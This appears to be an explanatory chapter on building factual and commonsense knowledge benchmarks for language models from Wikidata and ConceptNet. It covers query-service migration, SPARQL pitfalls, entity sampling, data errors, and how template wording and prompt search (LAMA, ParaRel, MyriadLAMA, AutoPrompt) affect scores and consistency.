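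Wikimedia kept an old full-graph service running for people who needed more time, then switched it off on 20 January 2026. It offered a 1.3 TB backup through March, according to *Decommission WDQS full graph endpoint (wdqs2009)* on Phabricator, its developers' public task tracker. Hanski and colleagues tried to have a program divide queries between the two graphs. It completed four of 14 sample queries with the simpler methods and six with the best one. Someone who needs both graphs is usually better off with a dump or an outside service that still holds all the data.

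In 2026, Wikimedia's staff proposed replacing Blazegraph with QLever, from the University of Freiburg. Wikidata's *SPARQL query service/WDQS backend update/Backend Replacement* reports that QLever met or beat all the staff's targets in tests that ran until March. At the time, the existing service had about one serious incident a week.

Patel-Schneider had compared four database programs before that, all with a complete dump from October 2024 on the same computer. One of the tests used 298 queries that people had really sent to the official service:

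| Program | Median time | Mean time | Mean, capped at 60 s | Errors | Unfinished after 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QLever | 0.10 s | 4.6 s | 2.3 s | 3 | 0 |
| Virtuoso | 0.46 s | 14.6 s | 8.5 s | 13 | 2 |
| Blazegraph | 0.51 s | 12.6 s | 10.2 s | 31 | 1 |
| MillenniumDB | 0.59 s | 103.3 s | 15.5 s | 0 | 43 |

The capped column counts every error as 60 seconds, so failing quickly doesn't improve a program's result. All four medians are under a second, which suggests that a simple query for a list of capitals would be fast on any of the four programs. The means differ because a few queries are very slow. Loading times differed even more. QLever took about 4.5 hours, while Blazegraph, whose first attempt failed, took over ten days.

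QLever was not always faster. Virtuoso was faster on queries that asked for distinct results, which often made QLever run out of memory. Patel-Schneider also ran the queries one after another on data that did not change. A reader commenting on *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* (Bluerasberry, 2026) objected that such a test cannot show how QLever performs with many users at once or with constant edits. That is a good reason for caution about the official service, but it hardly matters to someone querying a private snapshot.

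The same query on the same dump can produce different benchmarks depending on the query engine, which may matter more to benchmark builders than the engines' speeds. Virtuoso never returns more than 1,048,576 results and gives no warning when it cuts the list. QLever treats the numbers "1" and "01" as identical, which the standard does not allow.

The move to QLever was still incomplete as of the latest reports. Developers planned to start it in July 2026, and Bluerasberry expected it to finish by summer 2027. An August 2026 task on Wikimedia Phabricator lists guides for rewriting old queries and documentation that the team still had to update.

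### What breaks in old scripts

The commonest problem is this line, which older Wikidata scripts use to get names:

```sparql
SERVICE wikibase:label { bd:serviceParam wikibase:language "en" . }
```

In standard SPARQL, `SERVICE` sends part of a query to another database. Wikidata's official query service treats `SERVICE wikibase:label` as a special command that fills in labels, the readable names of items. Other query engines look for a database at that address and find none. When volunteers moved Scholia, a website about research that runs on Wikidata, to QLever, all the labels disappeared. *Rescuing Scholia #2* adds that fetching labels in the standard way made queries heavier, and more of them ran out of memory.

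The label command was risky even on Blazegraph. If an item has no label in the chosen languages, the command returns its Q-number, as the Wikidata Query Service's *User Manual* explains. A script that doesn't check for this can produce a question whose official answer is "Q3894". The command also usually fills in names after the rest of the query has run, so a script that used a name in a later calculation was unreliable. The `rdfs:label` lines in the two queries above avoid both problems, because they are ordinary triple patterns that any SPARQL program can run.

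Some old queries also use Blazegraph-only instructions, such as `hint:Prior`, which controls the order of execution, or `WITH` and `INCLUDE`, which name and reuse part of a query. Wikimedia's developers say in Wikimedia Phabricator's *[NEEDS GROOMING] Update Query Builder to comply with SPARQL 1.1* that the new service will not support them. A benchmark builder can delete the hints and write the named part as an ordinary subquery.

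The official service also predefines Wikidata's prefixes. Elsewhere, a script may have to declare each prefix it uses with a `PREFIX` line, which links the short form to its full address. The longer query above needs nine: `wd`, `wdt`, `p`, `ps`, `pq`, `wikibase`, `schema`, `rdfs` and `skos`.

It is also easy to make a mistake in standard SPARQL by looking for an optional value in one `OPTIONAL` block and that value's label in the next. If the value is missing, the second block is unrestricted and matches every label in the database. Putting the second block inside the first prevents this.

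The script should set the service's address at the top, so that a builder can easily run the same query on the official service and on QLever and compare the results to find truncated lists.

### Popular and obscure entities

A random sample of Wikidata items contains mostly things few people have heard of. Lubiana and colleagues count 37% of all items in the scholarly graph, which consists of papers and similar items. Sampling within a relation avoids the papers, but most of the sampled entities are still obscure. For example, most people with a recorded place of birth are not famous. Langlais notes that language models' memory is least reliable for less prominent entities.

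The score can therefore depend heavily on the choice of sample. Suppose a model knows the birthplaces of 80% of well-known people and 20% of obscure ones, and 90% of the people in the dataset are obscure. It would score 26% on a random sample, which measures its accuracy across the whole dataset, and 80% on a sample of well-known people, which measures its accuracy for that group alone.

The number of Wikipedias with an article on the subject is a convenient measure of popularity, since the query already returns it, but it is rough. Computer programs have written millions of short articles on villages, lakes and species for a few Wikipedias, including the Swedish and Cebuano ones, so an obscure lake may have articles in several languages. Page views reflect people's interest more closely, but they come from a separate source, they jump when the subject is in the news, and a builder must choose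 a language and a period. For a test in English, the average monthly views of the English article over a year or more would be a reasonable choice.

The popularity measure should usually apply to the subject of the triple. Filtering by the object would keep a tiny French village, because the object of its "country" relation is France, which is very popular.

Setting a minimum popularity is simple, but it removes the facts that are hard for a model. It would be more informative to record every subject's popularity in the file, draw equal numbers from several popularity bands, and report a score for each band. Readers can then see at which popularity levels the model lacks knowledge.

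### Wrong and inconsistent triples

Anyone can edit Wikidata, so some of its triples are wrong. When Pellissier Tanon, Weikum and Suchanek built the knowledge base YAGO 4 from Wikidata in 2020, they enforced strict constraints, for example that a birthplace must be a place and that a person has only one date of birth. This removed about 28% of the facts.

The 28% figure measures how badly Wikidata fits a strict scheme, and the share of false facts could be much lower. A true statement can fail a constraint because an editor filed one of its items under an odd class or under none. The constraints can also miss false statements. If Wikidata listed Lyon as the birthplace of a politician born in Lille, the statement would pass every constraint of this kind, since both are cities.

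The loose classes are a problem because a builder uses them to select entities. Wikimedia's staff had the same difficulty when they split the query service. They chose 49 classes of scholarly work from a list of more than 4,000, and the 49 include "Bachelor of Literature", which is a degree. A year after the split, a user pointed out that chapters of scholarly books were still in the main graph. A benchmark query can likewise include entities that don't belong and miss others that do.

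Requiring a source for each statement removes some doubtful facts, although many statements cite only a Wikipedia edition. The best check is still to look up a random sample of triples by hand for every relation. If 5 out of 100 triples are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 11%. Errors of that size made little difference to BERT's scores on LAMA, but they matter a great deal for a model that knows nearly everything in the test. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a model that knew every fact would score only about 95%.

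## How are ConceptNet triples turned into questions?

A ConceptNet benchmark takes little more work to build than a Wikidata one, but it is much harder to score because a question such as "A pond is for ___" has many correct answers. Most Wikidata questions about capitals and birthplaces have a definite answer, although Wikidata's facts can be wrong or out of date.

### What ConceptNet contains

Open Mind Common Sense, the project behind most of ConceptNet's everyday facts, began in 1999. In *ConceptNet in Context*, Speer (2020) gives the motivating example of improving web search by recognizing that someone who types "my cat is sick" probably wants a nearby vet. Volunteers needed no expertise because they contributed ordinary sentences, which Hugo Liu then converted into the first ConceptNet graph. ConceptNet's project wiki also lists expert-made dictionaries and online games among the sources.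 In one game, Verbosity, a player gives hints about a secret word for another player to guess, and the hints become facts about the word.

Each triple has a weight, usually 1, that increases with the number and reliability of the sources supporting it. A benchmark builder can drop triples with low weights, but the weight is not the probability that a triple is true.

Unlike Wikidata's labels, ConceptNet's words and phrases often lack the articles or verb endings that a sentence needs, as in (musician, CapableOf, play musical instrument). Since version 5.7, ConceptNet has recorded a word's meaning when the source specifies it, but much of the data still consists of ambiguous words.

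The last ConceptNet release announced on the project's blog was version 5.8, in May 2020. It kept old entries from the English Wiktionary because a format change there had broken ConceptNet's import program. In April 2021, Speer left Luminoso, the company behind the site, and wrote that ConceptNet would continue but that she would no longer update this copy of the site (Speer, 2021). It is safest to treat ConceptNet as a fixed collection from 2020 or earlier. This matters less than it would for Wikidata because commonsense facts, such as what a pond is used for, rarely change.

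### Crowd-written sentences or templates

For each English triple with a single-token object, Petroni and colleagues built a LAMA question by finding a volunteer-written Open Mind sentence that contained both the subject and the object, then blanking out the object. If several sentences matched, they picked one at random. This avoids writing templates, but the wording varies within a relation, and some of it is clumsy ("You are likely to find a overflow in a ___"). Triples without a matching sentence can't be used.

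Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Common Sense Knowledge?*, instead wrote one template for each of 37 relations, based on common wordings in the Open Mind sentences. Here are some of them, with the number of questions each produced:

| Relation | Example | Template | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelatedTo | (punishment, sentence) | [X] is related to [Y]. | 287,459 |
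| AtLocation | (ferret, pet store) | Something you find at [Y] is [X]. | 7,644 |
| PartOf | (wheel, car) | [X] is part of [Y]. | 5,320 |
| HasProperty | (time, finite) | [X] can be [Y]. | 2,886 |
| UsedFor | (pond, fish) | [X] may be used for [Y]. | 2,145 |
| CapableOf | (raven, fly) | [X] can [Y]. | 697 |

RelatedTo alone makes up about 44% of the questions, while AtLocation, UsedFor and CapableOf together make up less than 2%. An average over all questions would therefore mostly measure word association, so averaging over relations is better.

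A single template often produces bad grammar, such as "You are likely to find ferret in pet store". Feldman, Davison and Rush (2019), in *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*, dealt with this by generating many sentences for each triple. They wrote several templates per relation and applied simple grammar changes in every combination, such as adding an article or turning "make" into "making". A small version of GPT-2 then scored each sentence, and they kept the most probable one. For the musician triple, some of the candidates were:

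| Candidate | Log-probability |
|---|---|
| musician can playing musical instrument | −5.7 |
| musician often play musical instrument | −5.5 |
| musician can be play musical instrument | −4.9 |
| a musician can play a musical instrument | −2.9 |

The last sentence wins because its score is closest to zero.

To test the method, Feldman and colleagues had BERT-large separate 1,200 true ConceptNet triples from 1,200 false ones, which others had made by swapping in a random element. They reported an F1 score, which is high only if the model accepts most of the true triples and few false ones. Joining the words of the triple gave 68.8, using one template per relation gave 72.2, and choosing among many sentences gave 78.8. Applying every grammar rule to every sentence gave only 74.4, partly because fixed rules produce phrases like "a star in an outer space".

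A fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning. The triple (golf, HasProperty, good) became "golf is a good", which is grammatical but means something else. In a second test, the model scored triples that other researchers had extracted from Wikipedia, and people rated the 100 highest-scoring ones from 0 to 4. Twelve of the 100 had sentences that distorted the triple. Those twelve averaged 1.18, against 3.22 for the rest, so a misleading sentence can lead the model to score a bad triple highly.

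### What happens when a template runs backwards

Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge*, adopted this approach for 32 relations, with two to four templates each and the original GPT as the judge of fluency. The chosen sentences worked better than the average candidate. With them, 20.0% of the correct answers were among BERT-large's top ten tokens, against 15.2% for the average candidate. (This measure is called hits@10. It counts how many of a question's listed answers the model finds, so it differs from P@10 when there are several.)

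Some relations nevertheless did far worse than in 2019, and others did far better. These are the hits@10 scores of BERT-base in percent:

| Relation | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | 2.3 | 42.1 |
| DerivedFrom | 10.7 | 32.0 |
| PartOf | 40.9 | 6.2 |
| AtLocation | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| CapableOf | 24.3 | 26.7 |
| UsedFor | 21.4 | 21.6 |
| MadeOf | 51.9 | 53.0 |

Both studies used ConceptNet 5.6, so differences in the facts are unlikely to explain changes this large. The published templates suggest that some of the changes came from wording that reverses the relation. Three of the four PartOf templates from 2022 do this. For example, "[X] has [Y]" turns (wheel, PartOf, car) into "A wheel has a car". Two of the three AtLocation templates are also backwards. DerivedFrom was backwards in 2019 and correct in 2022, when its score tripled.

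The change for IsA is harder to explain. Both lists include "[X] is a [Y]", but "is a kind of" appears under HasContext in the 2022 list, where it makes little sense. If that is a printing error and the phrase belonged to IsA, it could explain part of the rise.

A language model that picks the most fluent sentence may not catch a reversed template, because "A wheel has a car" is grammatical. Somebody has to read a few finished questions for every template. This takes minutes and might have prevented a 35-point error here.

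### What the models got right

On LAMA's ConceptNet questions, BERT-large had a P@1 of 19.2 and BERT-base 15.6. The other four models scored between 3.6 and 6.2. BERT-large scored higher on T-REx, at 32.3, but so did the frequency baseline, which scored 22.0 there and 4.8 on ConceptNet. BERT-large's lead over the baseline was therefore larger on ConceptNet, at about 14 points compared with about 10 on T-REx.

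High scores on a relation can still be misleading. MadeOf was among the highest-scoring relations for nearly every model that Kwon and colleagues tested in 2022. But when they looked at BERT-base's answers for 100 subjects, "wood", "metal" and "glass" were in the top ten for more than 70% of them. Its first answer for what butter is made of was "wood". The model had apparently learned to predict common materials largely regardless of the subject.

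The formula that Feldman and colleagues used to score triples gives one way to detect this. In its basic form, it compares the probability of an object $o$ with and without the subject $s$, for a relation $r$:

$$\text{PMI}(o, s \mid r) = \log P(o \mid s, r) - \log P(o \mid r)$$

To get the second term, they blank out the subject too. Suppose (with invented numbers) that "wood" has a probability of 0.10 whether or not the model sees "butter", while "milk" rises from 0.001 to 0.02 when it does. "Wood" would rank first under P@1, but its PMI would be zero, while the PMI of "milk" would be about 3.

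The models also confused opposite relations. For subjects that have both synonyms and antonyms in ConceptNet, 41% of BERT-large's top ten answers were the same for the synonym and antonym questions. Larger models did not clearly do better overall. GPT-3, with about 500 times as many parameters as BERT-large, had an average hits@10 of 18.9, though it was ahead on hits@100 (44.8 against 39.6). This comparison is rough because GPT-3 could use only templates that end with the blank. GPT-3, from 2020, is the newest model in any of these ConceptNet tests, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

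### When a "wrong" answer is true

Petroni and colleagues print ten randomly chosen ConceptNet questions, each from a different relation. BERT-large's first guess matched the answer key only once, for "Ravens can ___" ("fly"). These are four of the nine misses:

| Question | Answer key | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| A pond is for ___. | fish | swimming, fishing, bathing, fish, recreation |
| Time is ___. | finite | short, passing, precious, irrelevant, gone |
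| Birds have ___. | feathers | wings, nests, feathers, died, eggs |
| Joke would make you want to ___. | laugh | cry, die, laugh, vomit, scream |

Of the nine first guesses that counted as errors, about eight are true or at least sensible, such as that people swim in ponds and that birds have wings. The exception is that a joke would make you want to cry. Ten questions are too few for an estimate, but the 19.2% probably understates how often BERT-large gave a reasonable answer. When a question has several answers, LAMA removes the other known answers before ranking, but this cannot help when ConceptNet doesn't list them.

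The most direct remedy is to ask people whether the model's answer is true, but raters often disagree. When two people rated triples for Feldman and colleagues on a five-point scale from "doesn't make sense" to "generally true", their ratings correlated at only 0.50. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when raters always agree, was 0.23. Merging the five points into true and false halved the rate of disagreement, so a yes-or-no question is probably better. Raters must also decide whether a true answer is common sense. One of the model's top triples linked "vector bundle" with "manifold", which is correct mathematics but not common knowledge. Every new model also produces new answers for people to rate, so the benchmark takes much more work to use.

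Qasemi, Kezar and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Common Sense via Cloze Testing*, tried to keep the scoring automatic by giving partial credit based on how similar the word vectors of the model's answers were to that of the expected word. For "Leopards have ___ on their bodies", RoBERTa's top five answers were "scars", "tattoos", "spots", "scales" and "hair", which earned 0.20 out of 1. But words with opposite meanings, such as "hot" and "cold", have similar vectors because they appear in similar sentences, so the opposite of the expected word could earn more credit than a different but true answer. Qasemi and colleagues also point out that without human scores, nobody can tell whether a model failed or the question was unreasonable. One of their sentences was "The clock is ahead", which few people would complete as expected.

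NumerSense, a benchmark that Lin, Lee and colleagues released in 2020, mostly avoids the problem of multiple correct answers by testing only number words. It uses sentences like "A bird usually has ___ legs" from Open Mind Common Sense, and the model chooses among "no" and the numbers from zero to ten. Usually only one is right. People scored 96.3% and the best model, after fine-tuning, scored 54.06%, so flaws in the answer key are unlikely to explain the gap. But the test is very narrow, since most common sense doesn't involve counting.

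### Vague relations and ambiguous words

Even a perfect list of true answers would be of limited use for "Time is ___". HasProperty covers any property, unlike the narrower PartOf and MadeOf, so the list would be endless, and a model could get many questions right with bland words. Rewording the template doesn't help, because the triple doesn't specify whether the question is about length, value or anything else.

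*Probing Commonsense Knowledge in Pre-trained Language Models* (Loureiro and Jorge, 2022) introduced *SenseLAMA*, which deals with ambiguous words. A program matched the words in each triple to meanings in WordNet, a dictionary database. Loureiro and Jorge then added a vector for each of about 117,000 meanings to BERT-large's vocabulary, so that both the question and the answer could refer to a particular meaning. Asked what a mouse is made of, ordinary BERT answered "wood", "clay" and "bone". When the question specified the rodent, the top answers included "bone" and "leg". For the computer device, they were a type of plastic and two types of glass. For a third meaning, a timid person, they were still types of wood (redwood, ironwood and yellowwood).

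On 1,032 ConceptNet questions about common meanings, the modified model had a P@1 of 13.9 and a P@10 of 43.5. Scores varied a lot by relation:

| Relation | Questions | P@1 | P@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartOf | 33 | 36.4 | 75.8 |
| IsA | 120 | 27.5 | 62.5 |
| AtLocation | 328 | 14.0 | 47.0 |
| UsedFor | 162 | 7.4 | 36.4 |
| HasProperty | 47 | 4.3 | 38.3 |

The vaguer relations did worst under P@1, as expected if their questions have many true answers. Loureiro and Jorge consider P@10 more representative for this reason.

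Their comparison of different inputs suggests that the subject's ambiguity was not the main difficulty. They measured mean reciprocal rank, the average of scores that are 1 when the correct answer is ranked first, 1/2 when it is second, and so on. Replacing the subject's ordinary word with its exact meaning raised the score only from 0.165 to 0.177 on ConceptNet, but from 0.197 to 0.265 on relations from WordNet. Putting a dictionary definition before the question raised the ConceptNet score more, but a definition also gives the model facts about the subject.

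### Facts too obvious to write down

Even perfect scoring would not solve the remaining difficulty, which is that a model may rarely see commonly known facts in its training text. As Feldman and colleagues note, people seldom write what everyone already knows. For example, a text is more likely to mention that a sheep is black than that it is white.

In 2022, Kwon and colleagues counted how often the subject and object of each triple occurred together in their version of BERT's training text. Many pairs rarely occurred together, and for those pairs BERT-large was less likely to have the right object in its top 100 predictions. That fits the explanation, although a sentence can contain both words without stating the fact.

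Some everyday facts are also hard to express in one natural sentence. For these, *Alleviating the Knowledge-Language Inconsistency* (2021) replaces templates with a pair of real sentences, one about the subject and one about the object, and has a model judge whether the relation holds. This method requires a trained classifier, so it doesn't test only what the model learned beforehand.

When Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on a third of the ConceptNet triples, its average hits@10 on another third rose from 19.3 to 55.9. The gain may come partly from learning common sense and partly from learning which answers ConceptNet's contributors tend to give. Earlier researchers had found that many triples in a standard ConceptNet test set were rewordings of training triples, so a random split does not guarantee that the test facts are new.

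## How much does the wording of a template matter?

A triple has to be turned into a sentence before it can test a model, and different sentences for the same fact can produce different answers. In an example from *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), a model correctly completed "War Horse is an American war film directed by ___" with Steven Spielberg. But it completed "The director of the American war film War Horse is ___" with Keanu Reeves, and filled the blank with Christopher Nolan when the sentence began with it. It is hard to say whether this model knows who directed the film, and a benchmark with only one of these sentences would not reveal the inconsistency.

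### Writing a template

A template for causal models has to end with its blank, and LAMA's "[X] is a [Y] by profession" doesn't. Its "a" also doesn't fit professions like "actor". *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) lists an actor for whom BERT answered "lawyer" with this template, and the "a" may have contributed to the error. "The profession of [X] is [Y]" is a little stiff, but it avoids both problems.

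The blank should also take the same part of speech as the answers in the key. LAMA's template for citizenship is "[X] is [Y] citizen", but its key contains names of countries. BERT answered "Danish" for Jens Evensen, who was Norwegian, but "Norwegian" would also have been scored as wrong because the key has "Norway". "[X] is a citizen of [Y]" works for "Norway", although "Netherlands" would still need "the" before it.

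A template also has to suit every subject of its relation. Wikidata's "genre" relation applies to films and television series as well as musicians, but LAMA's template for it is "[X] plays [Y] music". In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) reused LAMA's relations but removed facts with genres such as "sitcom" and "thriller". They also dropped three of the 41 relations because the definitions were poor or the entities too mixed. Splitting a mixed relation in two and writing a template for each half would keep more of the facts.

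Many sentences leave the type of answer open. Either a place or a year can follow "Dante was born in". LAMA's template for a work's country of origin is "[X] was created in [Y]". For *The Sharon Cuneta Show*, Petroni and colleagues list BERT-large's top five answers as "Manila", "Philippines", "February", "December" and "Argentina", all of which fit the grammar. "The country where [X] was created is [Y]" would rule out the city and the months.

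Some relations are too broad for rewording to help. "Instance of" (P31) covers villages, albums, awards and much else, and "[X] is a [Y]" usually has several true completions, some more specific than others. It is better to restrict the subjects first, for example to settlements, and then write a template worded so that the missing word is a type of settlement.

LAMA's template for religion (P140) has several of these faults, so it makes a good exercise:

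| Version | Template | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Original | [X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion. | The blank isn't last. It also takes an adjective ("Islamic"), while the key has nouns ("Islam"). |
| Blank moved to the end | The religion that [X] is affiliated with is [Y]. | A noun now fits, but few people write like this. |
| Simpler wording | The religion of [X] is [Y]. | It suits a living person, but not a cathedral or a medieval king. |
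| Subjects restricted to dead people | The religion of [X] was [Y]. | Living people and buildings need their own templates. |

*How to Query Language Models?* identifies the mismatch between adjective and noun as the reason the religion relation gained more than any other from better questions. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, the template "[X] who converted to [Y]" scored 60 points higher than the original. However, most religious people never converted, so this template makes a different and usually false claim. A high score does not show that a template expresses the relation, so someone still has to read it.

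### The lower-bound argument

Petroni and colleagues found that, for some relations, other templates worked better than the ones they chose and others worked worse. They defended using one template per relation by comparing a language model with a knowledge base. If a knowledge base stores a relation as "works-for" and a user asks for "is-working-for", it returns nothing, yet researchers still measure its accuracy using the one name that works. By this analogy, a language model's score with one template is a fair lower bound on what it knows.

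The argument is easy to state exactly. Let $K_t$ be the set of facts that a model gets right with template $t$, and let $T$ be the set of all reasonable templates for the relation. If a model knows a fact whenever at least one reasonable template retrieves it, then

$$|K_t| \le \left|\bigcup_{t' \in T} K_{t'}\right|$$

This inequality is true by definition, since the set on the left is part of the set on the right. But it is a bound on knowledge only if the right answers come from what the model learned in training, and not from lucky guesses or from information about the answers that whoever chose the template put into it. The studies below show that the bound can be very loose, and that some methods of raising the score do put such information into the template.

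### Looking for better templates

*How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* was the first of these studies to look for better wordings systematically. The researchers collected candidates in two ways:

- **Mining.** They found Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact, and kept the words that connect them. "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" yields "[X] was born in [Y]". When the telling words are not in the middle, as in "The capital of France is Paris", a grammar parser picks out the phrase that links the two names.
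- **Paraphrasing.** A translation program turned a template into German in seven ways and translated each version back in seven ways. The researchers kept the versions to which the program gave the highest probability.

This gave up to 40 candidates per relation from each method. To choose among them, the researchers used a separate set of about 950 Wikidata facts per relation, none of which are in LAMA. They then tried the best single template, an average over the top few, and a weighted combination of all of them, with weights trained on the separate facts. These are the best P@1 scores on LAMA's T-REx questions:

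| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA's template | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Best single template | 34.1 | 39.4 |
| Weighted combination | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| Right with at least one template | 52.6 | 56.1 |

No one could get the score in the last row in practice, because it requires knowing which template to trust for each fact. But it shows how loose the lower bound was, since BERT-base could answer more than half of the questions correctly and answered fewer than a third with LAMA's wording.

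Tiny edits sometimes had large effects. Changing "plays in [Y] position" to "plays at [Y] position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 points. Changing "was created in" to "was made in" added 10.8 points, and changing it to "is created in" added 10.0. Most of the largest gains came from replacing rare or complicated wording. For example, changing "is a subclass of" to "is a type of" added 22.7 points.

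Some of the winning templates have the same defect as the religion template. "[X] died at his home in [Y]" beat "[X] died in [Y]" by 4.6 points, but it would be odd in a published benchmark because it is wrong for women and for anyone who died in hospital. It may score higher because Wikipedia uses the longer phrase mostly before the names of towns, which would narrow the answer to towns.

Some of the gains also came from common answers. The researchers computed a stricter score that averages accuracy across distinct answers, so that "French" counts no more than "Malayalam". On this score, always giving the most common answer gets 2.2 instead of 22.0, and the weighted combination improves BERT-base by 3.8 points (from 22.8 to 26.6) instead of 8.5.

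Wording can also change comparisons between models. ERNIE, a model with added information about entities, beat BERT-base by one point with LAMA's templates and by 4.2 points when each model used its own best combination of templates.

### Accuracy and consistency

The average score can stay the same under a new wording while many individual answers change. To detect this, researchers measure consistency, which is how often two templates for the same relation get the same answer from the model. With $n$ templates, each subject has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of answers to compare. If $a_i(s)$ is the model's answer for subject $s$ with template $i$, then for $m$ subjects

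$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{s} \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}[a_i(s) = a_j(s)]$$

The answers don't have to be correct. In this invented example, template A is "The capital of [X] is ___", B is "[X]'s capital city is ___", and C is "The government of [X] sits in the capital, ___". Correct answers are in bold.

| Country | A | B | C | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | **Kampala** | Nairobi | **Kampala** | 1 of 3 |
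| Kenya | **Nairobi** | Mombasa | Kisumu | 0 of 3 |
| Rwanda | Kampala | **Kigali** | **Kigali** | 1 of 3 |
| Ghana | Lagos | **Accra** | Kumasi | 0 of 3 |

Only two of the 12 pairs match, a consistency of 17%, even though each template scores 50%. Comparing only the averages would hide this effect of wording. The model gets every capital right with at least one template but none right with all three, so one could defend any figure from 0% to 100% for the share of capitals it knows.

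Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, a collection of 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations, to measure this on real models. Each relation has between two and 20 templates. They started with LAMA's templates, added the correct ones from the mined and paraphrased collection, searched Wikipedia for more, and wrote the rest themselves. Graduate students compared a sample of 156 new templates with the originals and accepted 95.5% as paraphrases.

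The ParaRel study measured consistency only on 31 N-to-1 relations, because other relations, such as a country's neighbours, can have several correct answers. It also restricted the models' answers to objects that occur in the relation, such as cities for a place of birth. This makes the task easier, so the accuracies below are higher than LAMA's. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), which revised ParaRel, keeps both restrictions.

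| Model | Accuracy, LAMA's template | Consistency | Right with every template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer every time | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 |
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0 | 52.1 | 16.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |

BERT-large gave the same answer to two paraphrases only about three times in five. This consistency was 92% for relations like "capital of" but 44% for "owned by". Even when two templates used the same words and grammatical structure and differed only in things like tense or word order, consistency was 78.7%.

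BERT-large's score on these facts depends on what counts as knowing one. It is 29.5% if the model must be right with every template, 48.1% if it must be right with LAMA's template, and 65.7% if any one template is enough. When every template is required, both RoBERTa models score below the baseline of always giving the most common answer.

The templates probably cause some of the inconsistency. For Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch politician, BERT-large correctly completed "was born in" with "Amsterdam", but "is native to" with "Madagascar". People mostly use "native to" for plants and animals, many of which are native to Madagascar. The templates are a less convincing explanation for the answers about iCloud, where "is developed by", "created by" and "was created by" produced Microsoft, Google and Sony.

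Consistency is not a useful goal by itself, as the first row of the table shows. Elazar and colleagues showed this by accident when they trained BERT-base to give matching answers to paraphrases. When they combined this with ordinary training on filled-in templates, consistency on 25 other relations rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and accuracy rose slightly. Without the ordinary training, consistency reached 80.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

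### A hundred templates per relation

In *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) tested wording on a much larger scale and on newer models. For each of LAMA's 41 relations, they wrote five templates, some in question-and-answer form, and had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times. After human review, their benchmark, MyriadLAMA, had 4,100 templates. They also varied the subject's name using Wikidata's aliases, which produced about 6.5 million prompts for 24,643 subject-relation pairs.

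Since the newer models are causal and the blank is often in the middle, the researchers instructed them to predict the missing word. They tested the models with this instruction alone and with four solved examples before the question. An answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted object. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Examples | Average template | Best template per relation | Right with at least one prompt |
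|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, whole-word version | none | 13.6 | 45.0 | 66.4 |
| Phi-3 small | none | 42.6 | 68.3 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 34.3 | 71.0 | 87.6 |
| Phi-3 small | four | 66.1 | 71.8 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | four | 72.7 | 77.3 | 86.3 |

Without examples, the average template retrieved less than half as much from Llama 3 8B as the best one. Of the two newer models, Phi-3 small led Llama 3 8B by eight points without examples but trailed it by almost seven with them. Without examples, Llama 3 8B gave a one-word answer only 16% of the time, against 89% for Phi-3 small, so its low score probably reflects trouble with the instruction more than a lack of facts.

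Using a single template per relation can also change which model scores higher. BERT-large trained with whole-word masking beat ordinary BERT-large on most of the measures that used many prompts, but lost to it on a single-template version of LAMA.

Zhao and colleagues use the last column as an estimate of the most a model could know. That reading is unwise for a relation with few possible answers, because each additional prompt gives the model another chance to guess right.

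The last column mixes facts that the average template fails to retrieve with lucky guesses, and the table doesn't show which are which. Suppose a model has learned nothing about continents, but one template always makes it answer "Africa", another always "Europe", and so on for every continent. No template would score above 28% on the members of the United Nations, yet the model would answer correctly for every country with at least one template. Real templates also bias models towards particular answers. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the subject with meaningless text, the "instance of" templates gave "science" an average probability of 8%, but "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements" gave it 53%.

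MyriadLAMA's consistency scores are also not comparable with ParaRel's, because MyriadLAMA accepts aliases such as "UK" and "Britain" and includes relations with several true objects. Two templates can therefore produce different answers that both count as correct. Llama 3 70B, tested with five templates and four examples, had an accuracy of 82% but a consistency of only 46%. If two templates are each right for 82% of the facts, both must be right for at least 64%, so many of the mismatches must be pairs of correct answers.

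### Prompts trained on known facts

Instead of collecting templates that people might write, a program can construct whatever text gets the most right answers. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, did this with a pattern that consists of the subject, a fixed number of "trigger tokens" and the blank. The trigger tokens are the same for every subject of a relation. The search works like this:

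1. Fill all the trigger positions with the token that marks a blank.
2. Pick one position and estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, how much putting it there would raise the probability of the right answers. The model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, gives this estimate cheaply.
3. Try out the most promising tokens and keep the best one.
4. Repeat with other positions, and finally choose the prompt that does best on facts held back from the search.

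The results are rarely English. The prompt for "position held" is "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___".

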